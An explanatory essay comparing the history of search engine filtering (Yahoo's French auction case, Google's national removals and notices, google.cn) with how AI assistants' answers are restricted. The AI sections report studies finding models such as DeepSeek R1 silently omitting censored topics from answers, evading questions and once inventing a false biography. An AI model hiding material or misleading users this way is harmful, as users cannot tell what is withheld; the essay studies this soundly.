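# What search engine filtering teaches about restricting the answers of AI assistants

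## How a search result is removed and how an answer is withheld

Search engine filtering means withholding web pages from search results because a government, a court, a private person or the search company itself objects to them. Since about 2000, companies such as Google and Yahoo have had to decide, country by country, how to respond when a state wants them to hide something their users are looking for. Such a demand is a filtering mandate, whether the state makes it by statute or through informal pressure. Three practices grew out of those decisions: telling users that something had been removed, limiting the removal to the country whose law required it, and leaving the market altogether, which is known as exit.

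AI assistants now face similar demands. An assistant is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, that composes an answer in its own words, sometimes after searching the web. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast body of it. People now ask assistants many of the questions they once typed into a search box. Whether the search companies' practices would also work for assistants depends largely on how each system produces its results.

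### Where a search engine can remove a page

Google's guide for website owners divides the work of its search engine into three stages. In the first, crawling, a program named Googlebot downloads pages. The web has no central register, so Googlebot finds new pages by following links from pages it has already visited or by reading lists that site owners submit. In the second stage, indexing, Google's software analyses the text, images and titles of each page, groups near-duplicates and picks one page to represent the group. It may then store this information in the index, a database spread over thousands of computers. In the last stage, serving, the software finds pages in the index that match a user's query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's language, device and location. For example, a search for bicycle repair shops returns different results in Paris and Hong Kong.

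The broadest method is to remove a page from the search index, after which no query in any country will return it. A company can also keep the page in the index and omit it only from results shown to searchers in a particular country, which is a country-specific restriction. Google typically removes material everywhere when it breaks the company's own policies, but only in the country concerned when it breaks a local law.

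Removal can be narrower still. After a 2014 ruling by the European Court of Justice, people in Europe could ask Google to remove pages from the results for specific queries, in practice searches for their own names. The same pages could still appear in other searches, so the headline of an eWeek report from that autumn, *Google Deletes 170K URLs From Search Database Due to EU Privacy Rules*, is misleading.

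Google also removes suggestions that appear while a person is typing if they break its policies, such as those that link a named person to a serious crime without well-established evidence. This doesn't remove any pages from the results, so anyone can still find them by typing the whole query.

A search engine can also make pages harder to find without removing them. When Google receives many valid copyright complaints about one site, it may treat them as a sign of poor quality and rank the whole site lower. The site's other pages stay in the results, so Google has no removal to announce, but few people will scroll far enough to see them.

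In each of these cases the page stays online, and only the website's owner can take it down. Removing a page only from search results is usually called delisting.

### Where an assistant's answer can be restricted

An assistant produces its answer through a longer process than a search engine does, without a list of results to remove an entry from. A restriction can be applied at about five points in that process.

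The earliest point at which an answer can be withheld is the training data. A model can give little information about subjects its training text leaves out, even if nobody decided to restrict the assistant. Pan and Xu (2026) point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of online censorship have left some subjects, such as protests, largely absent from the Chinese text available for training. This can also affect models built outside China. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese.

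After this first training, developers train the model further to shape its behaviour. In one common method, people compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. Developers use such methods to teach a model to decline requests for help with weapons. The same methods can teach it to decline a question about a dissident, or to answer with a standard official statement.

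Both stages change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it produces, so a restriction imposed at either stage is a weight-level restriction. A restriction imposed outside the model is a serving-layer restriction. The company can put standing instructions, often called a system message, in front of every conversation. It can block certain sources when the assistant searches the web, and an assistant that relies on a search engine will also miss whatever that engine has delisted. A separate program can also check the user's question or the finished answer and block it. When Noels and colleagues tested Google's Gemini, developers could switch off all but a core set of these filters, while people using the ordinary app had no such control. Pan and Xu, testing Chinese services by hand, also found restrictions that affected more than a single answer, including whole conversations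 being shut down and deleted.

A company can apply a serving-layer restriction to users in one country without affecting users elsewhere, but a weight-level restriction is present in every copy of the model. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found, for example, that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, kept its restrictions on Chinese political topics when people ran it privately, with no DeepSeek server involved. A firm in another country that builds a product on those weights may therefore pass the restrictions on to its customers without anybody noticing. When one country's restriction affects users in another in this way, the effect is called leakage.

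From outside, it can be hard to tell whether the model itself or a filter around it withheld an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, used only hosted services. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes for some sensitive questions, which suggests that a filter blocked them before they reached the model. A fluent but evasive answer offers no such clue, and tests of a hosted service alone may not show whether the evasion came from the model's weights or from something around them.

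### Refusal and silent omission

An assistant can refuse, stating openly that it will not answer, or it can silently omit relevant material from the answer it gives. Noels and colleagues call these hard and soft censorship, and they divide refusals into error messages, preset messages and refusals in the model's own words. They assume that error messages and preset messages come from filters around the model, and that refusals in its own words come from its training. This assumption is reasonable, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

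In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) could estimate how common each is because R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. They took 646 topics from an archive of material censored in China and asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each. Twelve topics produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72, R1's reasoning contained keywords from the topic but its final answer contained none. Neither result occurred with 20 harmless comparison topics. Keywords are a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or repeat the keyword and still evade the question. Even so, an audit that counted only errors and blank replies would have found 12 cases and missed the other 72.

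False answers are harder to classify as censorship. Pan and Xu report that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. They count a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship because it keeps the correct information from the user. Noels and colleagues do not count such answers as refusals, because they consider a company unlikely to steer its model into making things up. Both positions are defensible. Models also invent biographies of people nobody wants to censor, so a single false answer is not enough to tell censorship from ordinary error.

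### One fact in both systems

Suppose a court convicted a former mayor of bribery twelve years ago, and someone with the power to do so now requires that the fact be hidden.

On a search engine, a query for the mayor's name returns ten links, and the fourth is a newspaper's report of the trial. The company removes it. The eleventh link moves up, so the page still shows ten, and a searcher who only counts them won't notice the change. But the missing report has a web address, which the company can record along with who asked for its removal. The company can also print a removal notice at the foot of the page. TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Google to Remove Links to Takedown Notice* (2017) quotes one of Google's notices, "we have removed one search result", which came with a link to the request. If the removal covers only one country, a searcher elsewhere can run the same query and find the report.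 Because search results are separate items that can be counted, the company can also include the case in a transparency report, its periodic public count of demands. Yahoo's *Government Removal Requests* gives, for each country, the number of requests, the number of items they named, and the percentage of requests after which the company removed something.

An assistant asked the same question might write a pleasant paragraph about the mayor's early career, the tram line and the two re-elections without mentioning the conviction. The model may have been trained to avoid the subject or given a standing instruction to do so, or the assistant may have been unable to retrieve the newspaper. It is also possible that nobody restricted anything, and that a short answer left out the conviction because other details filled the space. Models choose their words with some randomness, so the conviction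 might appear if the user asked again. There is no earlier version of the paragraph to compare it with, and it is not obvious whether a count of omissions should count sentences, facts, or every answer in which the fact might have appeared.

Researchers have tried to reconstruct the answers that models withhold. Qiu and colleagues fed R1's written reasoning into another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. This works only when the reasoning is visible, and V3 may have restrictions of its own. Noels and colleagues instead asked a panel of models about 2,371 political figures. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a particular point, such as an accusation of a specific crime, they counted its absence from a model's answer as an omission. They acknowledge that they have no independent standard for what an answer ought to mention. Their panel was mostly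 Western, which may exaggerate the omissions of other models, and some of the models that omitted the most also wrote the shortest answers. For the 57 figures born in China, the English answers reached the required agreement about crimes in only nine cases, so the method had little to compare against for the people about whom Chinese restrictions are most likely to matter.

No single model's answers could serve as the neutral text, either. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 prominent people. They found that the portrayals varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question, and that American models also differed from one another.

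Filtering can be hard to detect in search too. Rankings shift with the user's location and with every change to the algorithm, and a demoted page leaves about as little trace as a sentence missing from an assistant's answer. But the page a search result links to exists apart from the results page. A notice can point to the newspaper's report because the report has its own address, wherever it ranked.

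### Who wants the restriction

The case for telling users about a restriction depends on who demanded it, and Google's practice reflects this. The company sends copies of many legal demands to Lumen, a public archive at Harvard Law School. According to Google's *About Lumen*, it generally names the agency when a government makes the request. For a court order, it names the person who made the request and attaches the order unless the order is confidential. It also names copyright complainants. For defamation complaints, it usually withholds the individual's name but may make an exception when the public interest is high.

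There are good reasons for these differences. The case for disclosure is strongest when a state demands the removal, because a government that suppresses criticism of itself also has a motive to hide the suppression, and citizens cannot contest what they do not know about. A court order normally comes with reasons and some route of appeal, and both are more useful when people can read the order. When a private person requests the removal, a detailed notice can undo it. In the case that TorrentFreak reported, a Munich court made Google take down the link in its notice because readers could follow it to the offending addresses. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* reports that Google also stopped telling publishers which of their pages it had delisted at a person's request. A vaguer notice protects privacy better. Search Engine Roundtable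 reported that in 2014 users saw Google's European notice even on searches for people who had made no request, so the notice did not reveal who had made one.

When the company acts on a rule of its own, there is no outside party to name. It owes its users a published statement of the rule, clear enough that they can disagree with it or go elsewhere.

It is seldom clear from an assistant's refusal which of these parties is responsible. Pan and Xu received the reply "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information" from ChatGLM, a Chinese model, which could reflect either a state mandate or a company's caution. To test for state influence indirectly, they put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against a purely technical explanation, but they warn that their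 design does not establish regulation as the cause. Finding who was behind a search removal in the Lumen archive takes a minute, because every notice has a sender and a recipient, though the sender's name is sometimes blacked out.

Companies could supply the missing information themselves. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI promised further transparency when it significantly adapts that behaviour because of local laws. The *Model Spec* also limited how far localization may override its principles, but exempted legal compliance from those limits. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), making honesty and transparency one of its five central values. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the description of the highest-ranking rules now puts more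 weight on preventing violations of applicable law. Users cannot tell from this value or the general promise of transparency whether a particular answer is missing something.

### What the three practices need

Each of the three practices depended on conditions in search that may not hold for an assistant. To disclose a removal, a search company needed an item it could name and, ideally, a party it could identify as the source of the demand. An assistant can easily announce a refusal. But to disclose a silent omission, the company would first have to know that its system had made one, which is plausible when a filter cut the answer and much less plausible when training shaped it.

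To restrict results by country, a search engine had to know roughly where the searcher was and be able to treat that searcher differently when serving results. A hosted assistant also has a serving stage, but a restriction trained into the model's weights does not use it. To leave a country, a search company had to control the service it was withdrawing, as the operator of a hosted assistant does. A developer that has published its model's weights can close its own service in a country, but copies already downloaded there will keep running.

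## 2000 to 2005: the first country-specific removals and the first notices

### Yahoo in a French court

An early test of whether a company could hide something from one country alone involved Yahoo's auction site. In 2000, sellers on its American pages offered Nazi uniforms, medals and weapons. Anyone in France could open those pages, although French law forbids displaying such objects. Two French groups, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism and the French Union of Jewish Students, sued in Paris. In May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make the Nazi auctions impossible to reach through yahoo.com.

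Yahoo answered that it had no technical means of doing so. Its lawyers argued that it could not tell which visitors were French, and that a filter applied to everybody would block the pages for the rest of the world. Gomez put the question to three experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's early architects. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces much of their reasoning.

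The experts began with the IP address, the number that an access provider assigns to each customer who goes online. A provider can only assign addresses from its own registered blocks, so an address usually reveals the provider and the country. The French association of access providers told the experts that about 79% of connections carried an address recognisable as French, and a survey found that its members served 87% of people connecting from home. Multiplying these figures gives about 69%, and the experts settled on an estimate of 70%. Many of the remaining users were customers of international providers such as AOL, whose French subscribers appeared to be in Virginia.

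Laurie and Wallon proposed asking users whose IP address was ambiguous to declare their nationality, and storing the answer in a cookie, a small file on the user's computer. They expected the two methods together to have a success rate "approaching 90%". The order contains no calculation for this figure, which depends on how many people would answer honestly. In a separate opinion, Cerf objected that users might not answer honestly, and added that many considered such questions an invasion of privacy and would reject or delete the cookies. At the hearing, however, Cerf accepted the panel's estimate for IP addresses, according to the judge.

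Until then Yahoo had said that its only choices were to hide the auctions from everyone or from no one. The estimates gave the court a third option, an imperfect filter for France, and Gomez did not ask for a perfect one. Yahoo also showed French-language advertisements to people connecting from France, which gave him evidence that it was already locating its visitors. Yahoo called this technology crude, but Gomez replied that the company was presumably not wasting its money or misleading its advertisers.

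The auction site was unusually easy to filter, though. Sellers generally put the word "Nazi" in their descriptions because it attracted buyers, and Yahoo could check the delivery address of anything sold. A general search engine has neither advantage. The experts answered only for the auctions.

On 20 November 2000 Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day, or about $13,000 (Tagliabue, 2000, *French Uphold Ruling Against Yahoo on Nazi Sites*). He also ordered Yahoo's French subsidiary to warn users, before they followed its link to yahoo.com, that they might come across material that was illegal to view in France. Unlike a removal notice, this warning was meant to keep people away from material that was still there.

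In January 2001 Yahoo announced that it would stop carrying auctions of hate-related items worldwide. A LICRA spokesman quoted in News On 6's *Yahoo! To Ban Nazi Artifacts* (2001) said the result went "beyond what we could have hoped for". The BBC reported at the time that a Yahoo spokesman denied the ruling had prompted the change. The timing makes that hard to believe, but Yahoo had good reason not to appear to be obeying the order, because it was also asking an American court to block it. CBS News noted that eBay, by contrast, was already applying some of its rules on hate material only in Germany, France, Austria and Italy, where the items were illegal.

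### The sites missing from google.fr and google.de

Google could restrict material by country more simply, because it ran separate national versions of its search engine, such as google.fr and google.de. In October 2002 two researchers at Harvard Law School, Jonathan Zittrain and Benjamin Edelman, showed that Google was leaving sites out of some of these versions.

Google had published no list of removals, so Zittrain and Edelman, in *Localized Google search result exclusions*, looked for them by comparing google.com, google.fr and google.de. They started with several thousand sites that were known or likely to be controversial, mostly for white supremacist or related content. On each version of Google, they searched each site for pages that did not contain the nonsense word "asdfasdf". Almost no page contains it, so the search returned roughly the number of pages that version would show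 from the site. If google.com reported hundreds of pages and google.de none, Google had probably filtered the site in Germany.

Researchers found 113 sites that were wholly or partly missing from the French version of Google, 65 of which were also missing from the German version. Both versions drew on the same index of about 2.5 billion pages as google.com, so Google had not deleted the sites from the index. An outside programmer, Seth Finkelstein, noticed that some pages escaped the filter if their address included a port number, which most web addresses leave out. This suggested that Google was checking finished results against a list just before showing them, which would make the filter an early serving-layer restriction.

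The list had errors too. Some domain names had probably changed owners since Google blocked them, so the filter may have been hiding the new owners' sites because of what the previous owners had published. *Google quietly deletes 100+ controversial sites from search results* (McCullagh, 2002) described one of the missing sites, Jesus-is-lord.com, as a fundamentalist Christian site opposed to abortion.

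The figure of 113 is a minimum, because Zittrain and Edelman could only find removals among the sites they tested, and Google would not disclose the total. Google also gave differing accounts of who had requested the removals. A spokesman indicated to McCullagh that each one followed a specific complaint from a foreign government. In a statement quoted in *Google Filters Sites in France and Germany*, however, the company said it received complaints from "partners, users, government agencies, and the like". Later spot checks in Search Engine Watch's *Revisiting Google Censorship In Germany & France* found little or no sign that Yahoo's French and German versions were filtering five of the same sites. Either Google was removing more than the law required, or governments were not sending complaints to its competitors.

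Google gave users no sign of the removals. A search for Stormfront, a neo-Nazi group, on google.com listed three pages from the group's own site at the top. On google.de, those three were missing and the list began with the fourth result. "They simply presented the search results as if nothing happened," Edelman told a reporter. People in both countries could still get around the filter by switching to google.com, but they would have needed a reason to suspect that the local version was incomplete.

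### The Scientology complaint

When the study appeared, Google had already been telling users about another kind of removal for six months. In March 2002 the Church of Scientology complained that Google's results included pages from Operation Clambake, a critical website based in Norway, that reproduced the church's copyrighted material. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, protects a search engine from being sued over such links if it removes them promptly after a valid complaint. A search engine may refuse to remove them, but it then risks a lawsuit.

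Google removed the pages. It told the site, in a message that Boing Boing (2002) published, that Google would otherwise have faced a copyright claim "regardless of its merits". It also removed the site's home page but soon restored it, calling the removal a mistake. Free-speech advocates accused Google of censorship, and a small group of protesters, including Don Marti, the technical editor of *Linux Journal*, went to its headquarters.

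In early April, without announcing it, Google began to show a notice below search results when it had removed any of them because of a copyright complaint. The notice linked to a copy of the complaint at Chilling Effects, a new public archive run by several law schools and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Wendy Seltzer, a lawyer and fellow at Harvard, had founded the archive after a conversation with Zittrain, her former teacher. According to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*, they worried that companies had little reason to question complaints, and that nobody could study the effects of complaints that never reached a court.

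A user who searched for "scientology" within the Clambake site that month got about 1,250 results. Sherman reports in *Google Airs Scientology Infringement Demand* that a message at the bottom said Google had "removed 6 result(s) from this page" in response to a complaint under the copyright act.

The link in the message opened the complaint, which came from Moxon & Kobrin, a Los Angeles law firm representing the church. The archive had blacked out little more than the name and telephone number of the lawyer who wrote it. An attached chart listed the address of each disputed page and the infringement the church alleged. The pages were still online in Norway, so the user could copy an address from the chart into the browser and read what Google had removed. Marti wrote in *Google Begins Making DMCA Takedowns Public* that the hidden pages were "two clicks and a cut-and-paste" from the search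 results.

Google knew that the complaints it linked to might well contain the addresses it had removed. Its co-founder Larry Page and a colleague said so in a talk recorded as Stanford eCorner's *Google's Legal Issues* (2002), then joked, "We didn't tell you that, did we?" In 2017 a Munich court barred one link to such a complaint, overruling a lower court that had seen nothing wrong with it, as Inforrm (2017) reports.

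Site owners could also use Chilling Effects, which had a form for generating a counter-notification, a formal reply stating that the page did not infringe copyright. Google would forward it to the complainant and restore the page after 10 to 14 days. Andreas Heldal-Lund, who ran Operation Clambake, decided against filing one because it would have placed him under American jurisdiction. His case was an early example of a lasting problem with such procedures, which are of little use to people abroad who do not want to submit to the law behind the complaint.

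The complaint may also have hurt the church's cause. WWRN's *Google Runs Into Copyright Dispute*, a news report from that spring, says that so many people linked to Operation Clambake during the dispute that it rose two places in Google's results for "Scientology", to second, just below the church's official site. But this is weak evidence that notices generally draw attention to the pages they concern, because the links came from a public dispute and most complaints never cause one.

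### What the archive can and cannot establish

Chilling Effects changed its name to Lumen in 2015. By mid-2025 it held about 43 million notices referring to almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. Companies contribute voluntarily, and Google sends copies of complaints whether or not it acts on them. The archive's staff explain in Lumen's *About Us* that they do not check whether a complaint is valid or even genuine, so searchers who read one have to judge for themselves whether its allegations are true.

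The archive lets outsiders make that judgment, sometimes years later. In 2016 the law professor Eugene Volokh used it to examine about 700 court orders that people had sent to Google over four years. He found nearly 200 highly suspect and confirmed 80 as forgeries. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* found hundreds of cases in which people had copied an article they disliked, published the copy elsewhere with an earlier date, and complained that the original infringed their copyright. Google restored 52,000 links after seeing the newspaper's findings. Both investigations relied on the actual documents and would not have been possible with only a statement that something was missing.

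### Notices for German and French removals

After the October 2002 study, Google said it was exploring ways to tell users about removals under local law, similar to its copyright notices. The new notices took more than two years to appear. In the meantime, the German search industry agreed on a more organised system of filtering. In February 2005, Google, Yahoo, MSN and several other companies announced that they would block addresses on a list kept by a federal agency that classifies media harmful to minors.

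The agreement was voluntary, but the companies feared legislation if they did nothing, according to a report by the German news service Heise cited in Gasser's *Search Engine Filtering Agreement (Germany)* (2005). Gasser also reports that the agreement barred them from revealing which sites they were filtering. Users could complain that a search engine had failed to block something on the list, but EDRi, in *Search engines voluntarily block harmful content in Germany* (2005), found no procedure for challenging a site's inclusion. Palzer, in *Voluntary Self-Monitoring Body for Search Engine Providers* (2005), reports that the companies had not yet decided what to tell users or how to limit the filtering to Germany.

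Google seems to have begun showing notices for local-law removals around March 2005. On a help page quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Censors Web Results Sometimes* (2006), Google promised a notice for every such removal but warned that some made before March 2005 might not have one.

An example from December 2005 shows how little information a German notice could contain. Google had removed BME, a website about piercing, tattooing and other body modification, from its German results. A reader in Germany who searched for it sent Boing Boing (2005) the text of the notice. According to the notice, Google had removed three pages because of a legal demand, and the complaint could be read through a link. The linked page at Chilling Effects contained only a statement that a German regulatory body had reported an address as illegal. It did not include the complaint or identify the regulator,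 the address or the law. Shannon Larratt, who ran the site, was not sure what recourse he had, if any. The reader switched to google.com and found the site at once.

The form of the notice had hardly changed since the Scientology complaint, but Google published much less information with it. The church's lawyers had listed every address in their letter, and Google was free to pass it on. If BME was on the agency's list, the secrecy rule would explain why Google published so little. Google now generally sends Lumen the reported addresses as well as the agency's name.

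The older French removals remained hidden for longer. In January 2006 the American Nazi Party's site came first on google.com in a search for "nazi" but was missing from Google France. Search Engine Watch's *Google Now Censoring In China* gave this example and said that, as far as its author knew, Google disclosed no removals in France or Germany. The BME notice shows that this was wrong about Germany. A few weeks later, Google defended the notices on its new Chinese site by saying that it made similar disclosures under French, German and American law. The exception for removals before March 2005 probably explains much of the disagreement, since many of the French removals dated from 2002 or earlier.

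In 2008, Google was still the only major search engine giving such notices, according to *The Politics of Internet Control and Delegated Censorship* (Seltzer, 2008). About 200,000 people a month were clicking through to Chilling Effects from notices on its non-American results. Seltzer does not say how many people saw a notice and did not click, so the share who clicked is unclear. Those who clicked on a German notice could still reach the one-sentence entry from December 2005, which by then also served as the entry for the removal of all of rotten.com. German regulators said the site glorified violence. It also carried political commentary and photographs of the prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

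## 2006 to 2010: Google's filtered Chinese search engine and its withdrawal

In January 2006 Google opened google.cn, a search engine for mainland China whose results it filtered for four years to satisfy the Chinese government. Google had mostly hidden extremist sites in France and Germany, but in China it agreed to withhold most of what critics of the government had written on whole subjects, including the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

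### Google's case for entering

Google had offered a Chinese-language version of google.com since 2000, running it from California with no staff in China. By the end of 2002 it handled an estimated quarter of the country's search traffic, according to *Google's China Problem (and China's Google Problem)* (Thompson, 2006). In September 2002 the government had blocked the site completely for two weeks, and Google never found out why.

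The site worked badly even after the block ended. Traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through a few gateways, where filtering equipment commonly called the Great Firewall checks it for banned addresses and words. Ordinary searches were slow, and a search for a banned term could cut off the user's access to Google for several minutes.

Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, told two House subcommittees in February 2006 that google.com was unreachable from China about 10% of the time, Google's image search about half the time, and Google News almost always (Schrage, 2006, *Testimony of Google Inc*). A Google page took on average more than seven times as long to download as one from Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's share of the market had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had dropped below 30%.

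Schrage thought the poor connection was probably the main reason for the decline, but it can't have been the only one. He acknowledged that Baidu had improved its service and advertised heavily, and Thompson reports that almost a fifth of Baidu's traffic came from people looking for pirated music.

Google could fix the connection only by putting servers inside China, which required a licence that obliged it to filter. Schrage argued that a fast site with some results missing would still give Chinese users more information than a complete one that often failed to load. Most of these users were looking for local news, businesses or entertainment, and Google estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of queries.

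Google also promised to tell users whenever it had removed results, to keep the unfiltered Chinese version of google.com running alongside the new site, and not to host Gmail or its blogging service, Blogger, in China, where the police could demand users' data. Schrage said that if the plan failed, Google would "not hesitate to reconsider our approach to China".

### The critics, and what Yahoo had done

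Members of Congress questioned Yahoo, Microsoft and the equipment maker Cisco at the same hearing, but Thompson found that they attacked Google hardest, partly because of its motto, "Don't be evil". Jim Leach, a Republican from Iowa, told the company that "if this Congress wanted to learn how to censor, we'd go to you". Christopher Smith, who had convened the hearing, told Thompson that when Google sends somebody to a propaganda site, the site gains credibility from Google's name.

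That August, Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* accused the American companies of reinforcing a system of "arbitrary, opaque and unaccountable political censorship". One of its chapters, *How Multinational Internet Companies assist Government Censorship in China*, noted that Google's own employees were now filtering its results, which the state and internet access providers had done before 2006.

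The chapter also reports that Chinese bloggers worried google.cn would make it easier for the authorities to block google.com, since fewer people would protest if some version of Google still worked. In late May and early June 2006, around the anniversary of the massacre, users in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou reported that google.com was down while google.cn worked normally. Access had returned by 9 June. Neither Google nor the government explained the outage, so it doesn't prove the bloggers right. It does show that Google's second promise was worth little on its own, because Google could keep google.com running without users in China being able to reach it.

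Yahoo had gone much further. It had opened a Beijing office in 1999 and ran an email service on servers in China. In 2002 it signed a voluntary pledge of "self-discipline" for internet companies, which Google and Microsoft never signed. Court documents showed that Yahoo had handed over user data that helped convict at least four critics of the government. One of them, the journalist Shi Tao, was sentenced to ten years in prison for sending details of a government document on press restrictions to a website abroad. Yahoo said it had to obey local law and usually could not tell a political case from an ordinary criminal one. Human Rights Watch saw this as a reason for companies to keep user data out of China.

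Zhao Jing, a political blogger whose site Microsoft had deleted at the government's request, ranked the three companies for Thompson. He put Google first because it was improving what Chinese people could read and had avoided any service that could get someone jailed. Microsoft came second because its blogging tool still helped people speak publicly. Yahoo, which he called "a sellout", came last. Other Chinese bloggers were less forgiving of Google, and one called the new site "the Castrated Google". But Zhao's ranking suggests that avoiding services that could get users jailed was the most valuable of Google's three promises, because a reader may find a missing search result some other way, but nobody could give Shi Tao back his years in prison.

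### How Google decided what to filter

The Chinese government did not give Google a list of sites to remove. Licences forbade material that "damages the honor or interests of the state" or "infringes upon national customs and habits", among other things, and companies had to work out what that covered. Officials met weekly with the largest internet firms to warn them of topics likely to cause trouble, and telephoned with angry demands when a firm failed to block something. Thompson heard that police had dragged the head of one Chinese company into a conference room to berate him. Because the rules were vague and officials reacted angrily to omissions, firms had good reason to remove too much.

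Google's engineers built a blacklist by setting up a computer inside China and programming it to request foreign websites one after another. If the firewall blocked a site, Google added it to the list.

The test was an ingenious way to discover an unwritten rule, but the list it produced only copied the firewall's behaviour. It showed that the state was blocking a site, but not which law the site had broken, which office had made the decision, or whether anybody had made a mistake. Google did not publish the list or inform the owners of the sites on it.

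The list also does not explain everything google.cn did. From the start, the first page of results for "Falun Gong" showed only sites opposed to the movement. While developing google.cn, Google had considered removing every site that mentioned a controversial subject, including hostile ones. That would have left users with nothing to read on Falun Gong, but they would have been less likely to mistake the lack of results for an answer.

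### What the notice told users

When google.cn removed results, it showed a notice in Chinese with the remaining ones. Human Rights Watch translated the notice as a statement that, under local laws, regulations and policies, "a portion of the search results do not appear". The notice left out how many results were missing, their addresses, which rule they had broken and which authority was behind the removal.

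Human Rights Watch rejected Google's comparison with its French, German and American notices, which gave the number of results removed and linked to the Chilling Effects archive. It thought Google could at least have told Chinese users how many results were removed and why.

It was right about the number, since Google's software must have been able to count the removals. A reason was harder to give because Google had inferred the removals from a computer's failed connections. Google said the notice was not "a tremendous advance in transparency" but was still a meaningful step.

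Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had modest hopes for it. Users who searched for forbidden terms could "notice what's missing, or at least notice the local control", he told Thompson. They could find out what was missing by running the same search on google.com, when it was working, and comparing the results. Some critics suggested that Google publish its whole blacklist in the United States, but it never did.

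Google's executives signed the licence in December 2005, added the notice without asking permission and waited to see how the government would react. Researchers found the notice still in use in 2006, in 2008 and in the site's last months, so the authorities evidently tolerated it. Thompson's reporting suggests that they did so because the Communist Party made no secret of its internet controls. An industry body even gave companies annual awards for self-discipline. The notice told users that the state restricted search results, which most of them already knew, without revealing what the state was hiding.

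### What the audits found

Between May and August 2006, Human Rights Watch tested google.cn, Yahoo China, Baidu and a trial version of Microsoft's Chinese search engine, MSN. It first searched for 25 websites, most of them politically sensitive. Google.cn found 17 and showed its notice for the other eight. MSN found 15 and parts of five more. Yahoo found eight and parts of two more, and for 14 of the rest it reported only that there were no results. Baidu showed a link to each address and left the firewall to block it.

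Human Rights Watch then tried 25 search terms, 20 of them sensitive. Google.cn showed its notice for every term except Microsoft, Paris and the Chinese city of Dalian. The notice appeared even for two Chinese celebrities whom the testers had included as harmless comparisons. Baidu had no notice, and Yahoo had none until 27 July 2006. Yahoo then put one on every page, whether or not it had removed anything, so users could not tell from it whether their own search had been filtered.

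These tests bear on the companies' main defence, that Chinese users were better off with them than without them. The defence held up fairly well for Google and Microsoft, whose results included more material unwelcome to the government than Baidu's did. Yahoo's results were about as restricted as Baidu's. Boing Boing's *Which search engine is worst censor in China?* (2006) reported that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, reached much the same ranking that June. However, both groups were testing sensitive material, and Human Rights Watch found that results could change within a day.

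Two years later *According to Local Laws and Corporate Policies*, a study by Puxley at Dalhousie University in Canada, examined google.cn alone. In May 2008 Puxley collected results for search terms about Falun Gong and Tibet. The study recorded whether the notice appeared, compared the first ten results on google.cn with those on google.ca, the Canadian version, and checked whether each missing page was in google.cn's database. The database check matters because two national versions can rank pages differently without any filtering. Google was filtering 81% of the searches and 38% of the web addresses. Puxley attributed 6% of that 38% to overblocking, the removal of more than the rules required.

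The 81% figure does not contradict Google's estimate of under 2%, because Google was estimating the effect on all searches in China and Puxley chose two of the most heavily restricted subjects. Schrage's small percentage was reassuring only about the average search. Someone searching for information about Tibet would have encountered the filter most of the time, and the notice looked the same whether one result was missing or most of them were.

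Nart Villeneuve, a researcher at the University of Toronto, compared google.cn with the Chinese search engines of Yahoo, Microsoft and Baidu in a study released in June 2008. The comparison was difficult because, as Villeneuve explained in a project description on China Digital Times, the companies filtered by different methods, only some showed notices, and their servers were in different places, so the firewall could interfere with some results and not others.

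Villeneuve found little overlap between the sites that the four companies removed. According to Forbes (2008), Google at times removed the BBC while Yahoo allowed it, Yahoo sometimes removed Voice of America while Google did not, and only Microsoft removed entries from the Chinese Wikipedia. Villeneuve concluded that the companies themselves were choosing exactly what to remove, though perhaps with some official guidance (quoted in China in the News, *Report zur Selbstzensur von Suchmaschinen in China*, 2008). His colleague Ronald Deibert warned a congressional commission of "anticipatory over-blocking", in which eager companies remove sites that the state has not blocked.

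The companies filtered different sites, which is good evidence that they had no common list. It is weaker evidence that any one of them filtered more than officials wanted, since nobody outside the government knew what officials wanted. But it weakens the defence that the companies were only obeying the law. If Yahoo could show the BBC and keep its licence, removing it was at least partly Google's decision.

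The largest test came just before google.cn closed. Zhu, Bronk and Wallach (2011), in *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering*, sent about 44,000 popular Chinese search terms to google.cn and google.com between August 2009 and March 2010 and compared the number of results each site reported. These counts vary for many reasons other than filtering, so only very large gaps were evidence of it. In the 66 most extreme cases, google.cn reported less than about an eighth as many results as google.com. Of those terms, 34 were pornographic and 28 were political. The widest gap was for Chai Ling, a leader of the 1989 protests, with 34 results on google.cn and 230,000 on google.com.

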